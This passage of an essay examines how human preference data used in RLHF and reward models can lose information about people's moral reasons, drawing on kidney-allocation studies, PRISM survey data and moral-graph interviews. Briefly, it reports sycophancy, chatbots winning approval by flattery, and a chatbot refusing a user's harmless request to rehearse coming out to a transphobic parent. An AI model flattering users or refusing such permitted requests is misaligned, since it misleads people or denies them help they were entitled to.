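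None of the experiments on contact, stories or argument included all these tests. For stories, Kalla and Broockman came closest, because they compared conversations that differed only in whether the canvasser and voter exchanged stories. But the canvassers who exchanged stories also listened without judging, and voters may have been responding to that. In the 2016 study, voters who had talked about transgender people were more supportive of a law against discrimination even after seeing arguments against it, which makes a passing mood a less likely explanation.

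Among the studies of argument, the second study of meat comes closest, because it separated the reasoning from the film. It would have come closer if some students had read an equally eloquent article that argued for the same conclusion but contained an obvious fallacy. If those students had changed their minds as often as the students who read the original article, the quality of the argument could hardly have mattered.

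The best sign that people in the contact studies were responding to evidence is that they changed their beliefs about what they could observe. The Norwegian soldiers changed their minds about work but not about immigration, and the Iraqi players changed theirs about their fellow footballers but not about strangers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since people may have kept their beliefs about strangers out of stubbornness.

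Sometimes, though, a person has good reason to generalize from the people he has met. A warder on Robben Island may have believed that all the prisoners were violent because his superiors told him so. If he then found that his superiors were wrong about the men on his own corridor, he had reason to doubt what they had told him about prisoners he had never met and about why the country needed such a prison.

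## What human preference data can supply for AI systems

A teacher who is unsure about reading out the marks might now ask a chatbot, whose developers will have influenced the answer. A chatbot begins as a language model, a program that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. They then train it further to give answers that people want, relying heavily on preference data, which are records of people's choices between two or more options. If moral experience is evidence, these records might contain a good deal of it, depending on what a choice can record and what developers do with the data.

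### From choices to scores

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It works roughly as follows.

1. The chatbot writes two answers to the same question.
2. A person, usually a paid rater, chooses the better one.
3. After many such choices, the developers fit a second program, called a reward model, which gives each answer a score. Answers that raters chose should score higher than answers they rejected.
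4. The developers train the chatbot to write answers that get high scores.

The third step usually relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If rA and rB are the scores of answers A and B, the probability that a rater chooses A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If the scores are equal, the probability is one half. If A leads by 1, it is 73 per cent, and if A leads by 3, it is 95 per cent. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score would change nothing.

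Suppose the teacher asks whether it is fair to read out the marks. Answer A says the practice humiliates the weakest pupils and should stop, and answer B says it is fair if the head does it kindly. Of 100 raters, 60 choose A and 40 choose B. These choices are most probable when the scores set P(A over B) to 0.6. Rearranging the formula then gives rA − rB = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405.

Two different groups could produce this result. In one, everybody is unsure, and each rater would choose A six times out of ten. In the other, 60 raters are certain that the practice is cruel and 40 are certain that it is fair. The score difference is 0.405 either way. The developers could tell the groups apart by asking everyone the same question twice. About 52 per cent of the unsure raters would give the same answer both times (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with all of the certain raters. But fitting a reward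 model to everyone's pooled choices discards the information about who made which choice.

The scores also don't separate how much better people think A is from how consistently they choose the option they think is better. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general formula that multiplies the value of each option by a number, β, which is higher for people who choose more consistently. A difference in value of 0.405 with a β of 1 predicts the same choices as a difference of 4.05 with a β of 0.1. So a slight preference among consistent raters can look the same as a strong preference among inconsistent ones.

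The count doesn't include the raters' reasons either. One rater may choose A because she remembers hearing her own name last, and another because A is shorter, but both choices count equally. Training can then turn a modest majority into a uniform policy. A chatbot that always gave the higher-scoring answer would give A to every teacher who asked, as if all 100 raters had chosen it.

### What a rater's choice is evidence of

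Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that "preference" can mean a disposition to choose something, a liking for it, or a judgement that it is better all things considered. A rater who chooses response A may simply like how it reads, which is evidence only about the writing. She may instead wince at response B's suggestion that the head could do it kindly. Because her wince is a felt reaction, it is defeasible evidence that B has missed something.

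She may also have thought about the matter for years and concluded that such readings are cruel. Her choice then reflects a considered moral belief, but the developers learn even less from it than the new colleague learned from the older teacher's bare verdict, because the colleague at least knew that the verdict was about cruelty.

The rater may also be following instructions. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT in 2022, it asked raters to consider whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless, then combined everything into one score. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that raters often judge how well an answer does a particular job, such as following a user's request, rather than whether it is good overall. A rater who sees nothing wrong with reading out the marks may still choose A because her instructions tell her to prefer answers that mention possible harms. Her choice is then mainly evidence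 of what whoever wrote the instructions thought, and the choices of a hundred raters following the same instruction are not a hundred independent pieces of evidence.

People's choices don't always reflect what they say they want. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, checked 50 conversations from a survey in which truthfulness was the most common request. Twelve of the chatbots' answers made factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the answer with the most mistakes. Another user dismissed correct answers about the safety of COVID vaccines as propaganda. These are only a few cases, but they show that people who sincerely want the truth can still reward false answers.

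Developers could learn more about what raters are responding to by changing one thing at a time. If raters prefer response A to response B, but switch once developers rewrite B in A's warmer style, they were probably judging the style. If they switch when the instructions no longer mention harm, they were probably following the instructions.

### Kidney choices that change from day to day

Some researchers ask people to make moral choices directly. In an early example, the Moral Machine, people chose whom a self-driving car should spare. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight features, including the patient's number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add, and the number of violent crimes the patient had committed.

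Participants made 60 choices per session, in up to five sessions over as much as two weeks. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, with the details reordered so that people would not recognise them. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 completed at least three sessions and passed all the attention checks.

These 404 people departed from their own usual answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the choice. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. Twenty per cent is higher than it sounds, because even someone who chose by coin toss would depart from her usual answer only about 34 to 38 per cent of the time. Whichever patient she chose more often would count as her usual answer.

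The changes were not purely random, however. People were less consistent on choices that their other answers suggested they would find hard, and when they took more features into account. Those who took longer also tended to be slightly less consistent, which is a problem for using response time to identify considered judgements.

Some participants also seemed to change how they decided. The more consistent half tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. Perhaps they were tired and fell back on whatever mattered most to them, or making the choices helped them work out what they thought. Developers should ignore the change if it came from tiredness, but prefer the later answers if participants had worked something out. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which happened, even when researchers follow the same people over time, and that developers need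 records of people's reasoning.

The study covered only hypothetical choices, and the participants were not doctors. Two weeks is also a short time for a moral view to change, whereas many of the warders on Robben Island spent years with the prisoners.

### Moral views that leave no trace

Even perfectly consistent choices can fail to show what a person cares about most. Flanigan and Si (2026) prove in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* that, under their model of how people answer, some moral views have no effect on choices about single cases. These are views about how a whole set of decisions should turn out, such as the view that everyone should get an equal share.

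In a rough version of one of their examples, a school is giving two prizes, and only Ana and Ben could win them. Their teacher cares a great deal that each should get one, but she also slightly favours Ana, her niece. A developer is building a program to award prizes as the teacher would, and asks her about each prize separately. It would be fair to give this prize to Ana if Ben is getting the other, and to Ben if Ana is getting the other. The teacher doesn't know who will get the other prize, so her concern for equality favours neither child, and her slight preference for Ana decides both answers. The developer concludes that Ana should win both prizes, which is almost the worst outcome by the teacher's own standards.

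Asking more questions of the same kind would not help. The developer would need to ask the teacher which complete list of winners she prefers. The result depends on people answering each question without seeing the other decisions, and a real teacher might remember choosing Ana for the first prize and choose Ben for the second. But raters who compare two answers to one person's question also see only a single case, so they cannot express the view that a chatbot should treat similar people alike.

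Flanigan and Si also worry that a forced choice hides indecision. Someone who must say whether a trolley should hit a plastic bag or an old sandwich has no reason to care which it hits. Someone who must choose between her mother and a thousand strangers may care so much about both that she can't decide. If both people choose at random, their choices look the same.

Such indecision seems to be common. Flanigan and Si examined interviews with 20 people who each talked through three choices between kidney patients. Eighteen showed at least one sign of indecision, such as going back and forth or saying the choice was hard. One said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

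Flanigan and Si simulated people with known priorities and fitted a program to their choices to find out how much harm forced choices could do. The table shows how much worse the program's decisions were than the best ones, as a share of the gap between the best and worst available.

| What the simulated people did when undecided | Average loss | Largest loss on a single decision |
|---|---|---|
| Chose at random | 0.5 per cent | 21 per cent |
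| Went by the most important priority that settled the matter | 1.1 per cent | 17 per cent |
| Chose whoever was most like themselves | 2.6 per cent | 39 per cent |

The average losses are small, so forced choices may be good enough for many purposes. But a small average loss doesn't help a patient who loses a kidney because of the program's worst decision.

The program learned faster when the simulated people could say that they were undecided. In one setting, its average loss after 25 questions was 0.03 per cent, compared with 1.2 per cent for forced choices under ideal conditions. The simulated people reported their indecision accurately, but real raters might use the option to avoid thinking.

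### How people reach a decision

A program can also predict choices well but be wrong about how people make them. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, tried to model the actual process more closely. In their models, a person first simplifies each piece of information and then compares the options. For example, some people consider only whether a patient has dependants, so four count the same as one, whereas a standard model would usually give four dependants four times the weight. Some people then just count how many features favour each patient.

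Cousins and colleagues report that their models predicted choices between kidney patients at least as well as earlier models did. The models could also help people examine their own choices. A researcher could tell a participant that she seems to treat patients with one child the same as patients with four, and ask whether she means to, since her choices alone don't show why. She might answer that any child needs a parent, which is a moral reason that other people can discuss. Or she might realise that she had been taking a shortcut, which is a reason to give her choices less weight.

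### The case for preference data

Despite these problems, choices have advantages. Choosing between two answers is quick and takes no skill at writing, so developers can ask many people, including those who would never write down their views on ethics. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale criticize RLHF but acknowledge that it has led chatbots to give answers that users prefer and fewer harmful ones.

Raters can also react to things that no theory predicted. Suppose a company's guidelines say that a chatbot should answer medical questions as directly and accurately as possible. A man writes that he has just learned he has cancer and asks what happens next. Raters keep rejecting accurate answers that open with survival rates, though few of them can say exactly why. Their choices are a recalcitrant experience for whoever wrote the guidelines, because the guidelines seem to favor the answers that raters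 reject. Preference data can include many such unexplained reactions.

In practice, developers get only part of these advantages. Raters can react only to the answers they see, so if both answers open with survival rates, their choices will not show that this is a problem. Developers also often recruit a small or unrepresentative group of raters, and even a thousand well-paid office workers may never notice what is wrong with an answer about being evicted.

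### Preferences as evidence and as a target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that developers can fit scores to people's choices for narrow tasks, such as planning a trip, where people are willing to trade comfort against time. But they object to building a general-purpose system to do whatever people prefer. IEAI (2026), an ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, repeats their claim that most widely used AI systems rest on the assumption that acting on people's preferences means acting on their values. Researchers often make this assumption too. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 papers and reports that most do not define values and rely heavily on "preferences" as a stand-in.

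Some argue that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from reasons and values. Suppose two raters both choose an answer that opposes reading out pupils' marks, one because it humiliates pupils and the other because marks are private. If they are then asked whether the head teacher may announce only the top mark, the first rater may see no harm in it, while the second will object. A developer who knows only that they agreed on the first question can't predict that they will disagree on the second.

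They also argue that some options are too different to rank. A woman might have to choose between staying in a democracy where she risks severe poverty and moving to a country that offers security but no political freedom. She may think neither option is better without thinking they are exactly equal, but a single score can only place one above the other or make them equal. The standard theory of rational choice covers how to satisfy preferences but not which preferences are acceptable, so Misak's sadist could satisfy his efficiently and still count as rational.

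Good evidence can be a bad target. A thermometer can show a nurse that her patient has a fever, but if she only wanted a reading of 37 degrees, she could hold the thermometer under a tap. Similarly, a chatbot trained to win approval can sometimes win it by flattery. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note that researchers have found such flattery, which they call sycophancy, in most models.

A defender of preferences might reply that the target should be what people would prefer if they were well informed and had thought carefully. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) answers that somebody then has to decide what counts as being well informed and which influences distort a choice, and people's preferences don't settle that. If being well informed means having taken account of all relevant experience and argument, then the target is close to what Misak means by a true belief.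 Raters' choices would then be defeasible evidence of the target rather than a direct record of it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that each AI system should follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate these standards. A good school secretary does not alter a pupil's marks because a parent would prefer it, and an AI assistant could have similar limits. But people will bring their moral views to the negotiation, so developers will still need to know those views and what supports them. The parties may also agree on something wrong, as the teachers and parents did when they all thought reading out the marks was fair.

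### Asking people for reasons and experiences

If people's choices don't reveal their reasons, developers can ask for them. In the PRISM survey, 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries described in a few sentences how an AI system should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale sorted the answers by the values people mentioned. Truthfulness appeared in 49 per cent of them, and no other value appeared in even a quarter.

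But people meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted claims that experts agree on, some wanted to hear all sides and judge for themselves, and a few wanted unpopular views they thought others were suppressing. People disagreed openly on other subjects. Of those who mentioned whether AI should seem human, 57 per cent wanted it to and 33 per cent did not. Of those who mentioned limits on what it may say, 65 per cent wanted them and 23 per cent did not. Many also added conditions, such as that a chatbot should not use abusive language unless the user asks for it.

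Stated reasons preserve distinctions and arguments that a count of choices leaves out, and other people can examine and criticise them. But they also introduce new distortions. The PRISM answers averaged 40 words, so they show what first came to mind, and someone who didn't mention fairness may have taken it for granted. Readers also have to interpret the answers. When two people independently sorted a sample, their agreement was only 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

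People may also be wrong about their own reasons. Keswani and colleagues asked participants who had finished all five sessions to rank the features and describe how they had decided, and recorded where these accounts differed from what their choices suggested. A mismatch doesn't show whether the account or the choices are better evidence. A man who says that past crimes shouldn't matter, but keeps choosing the patient without a criminal record, may be deceiving himself, or he may hold a sound principle that he finds hard to apply.

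A few PRISM respondents described their own experiences. One wanted to rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent and was frustrated when a chatbot refused to play the parent. A developer might have considered refusal the cautious option, but this account is evidence that it had a downside for the user. A choice between two polite refusals or a general statement about safety would not have revealed that downside.

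Accounts like this preserve first-person evidence about what a policy is like for the people it affects. They have the faults of any retold story, and developers can add another if they keep only a story's category when they turn it into training data. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's category for views on limits included both this complaint and one person's demand that chatbots allow "supposed 'hate speech'". The category alone would not show what the policy was like for the person in the first complaint. Counting similar accounts would show how common the problem was, but would not settle whether the chatbot should have refused.

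### Recording judgements before and after discussion

Developers could also ask people to judge a question, discuss it, and judge it again. Suppose the 100 raters choose in private, hear from some pupils, talk to one another, then choose again in private and say what changed their minds. If the vote moves from 60–40 to 80–20, and most of those who switched say they had not realised that some pupils felt ill on the morning of a reading, the second vote is better evidence than the first.

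A record like this preserves how beliefs respond to evidence and argument, which Keswani and colleagues could not recover from the repeated choices in their data. But discussion can also make raters' judgments less independent. If the 20 raters switched because the most confident person in the room spoke first, the second vote is worse evidence than the first, even though the majority is larger. The raters may not know this is why they switched, or may not want to admit it. The developers could check by dividing the raters into several groups that never meet and seeing whether every group's votes shift in the same direction.

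An earlier project, Collective Constitutional AI, looked for principles people could agree on. Participants proposed statements and voted on one another's, and those with the broadest support became instructions for a chatbot. One successful statement was "The AI should always do the right thing". Hardly anyone would vote against it, but it doesn't help the chatbot answer the question about the marks. Looking for agreement can favour statements vague enough for everyone to accept.

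### Interviews about values

Edelman and colleagues think that both preferences and plain text mix values with other things. A person's choices may reflect addiction or social pressure, and a written statement may be a political slogan. If she wrote the statement with a chatbot's help, it may be a suggestion from the chatbot that she accepted because it sounded reasonable. They propose "thick models of value", which restrict what counts as a value and record how values are related. For example, such a model might exclude anything a person wants only as a means to something else, and might count one value as an improvement on another if it corrects an omission in the other.

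Recording how values are related would make it possible to distinguish moral progress from other changes in values. In preference data, a society's rejection of slavery would look like any other shift in preferences, because the data would not include the reasons for it. However, Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that most work on thick models is still theoretical.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) reports a trial with a representative sample of 500 Americans. A chatbot interviewed participants about how an AI system should answer three divisive questions, one of them from a Christian girl who was considering an abortion. It asked what they would pay attention to in choosing a good answer, and their replies became short descriptions of values. Participants then judged which of two values was wiser in a given situation. The researchers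 combined these judgements into a "moral graph", which links each value to others that people thought wiser.

About 89 per cent of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89 per cent thought the result fair, even if others had not judged their own value the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience often did well, although the researchers had not decided in advance who should count as an expert. On the abortion question, these included values from women who had themselves sought advice about abortion.

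This method preserves considered judgements about particular situations and some of what people have learned from experience, but it may also distort them. Some participants first said that the chatbot should tell the girl not to have an abortion because the Bible forbids it. After reflection, they talked about helping her consult trusted people with more life experience. They may have found what they cared about most, but they had also moved from asking whether abortion is wrong to asking how a chatbot should treat someone who is considering one. People who disagree completely about the first question can agree about the second, so their agreement is useful to a developer but is hardly any evidence about whether abortion is wrong.

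The interviewer may also have influenced them. Edelman and colleagues warn that a system can treat its own suggestions as a person's values, and an interview with a chatbot carries the same risk. Researchers could test for this by having several chatbots and some human interviewers question similar people, then comparing the values each interviewer records. Most participants thought the result was fair, but this doesn't rule out influence, because people can be satisfied with values that someone else suggested to them.

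Participants who judge which of two values is wiser are also choosing between two options, so if 60 per cent prefer one value, the researchers still can't tell from that figure whether everyone was unsure or two camps were each certain. However, the moral graph records what each value is and which situation it applies to. Someone who thinks the majority was wrong about the girl can find the judgement they disagree with and argue against it, which they couldn't do with a score of 0.405.
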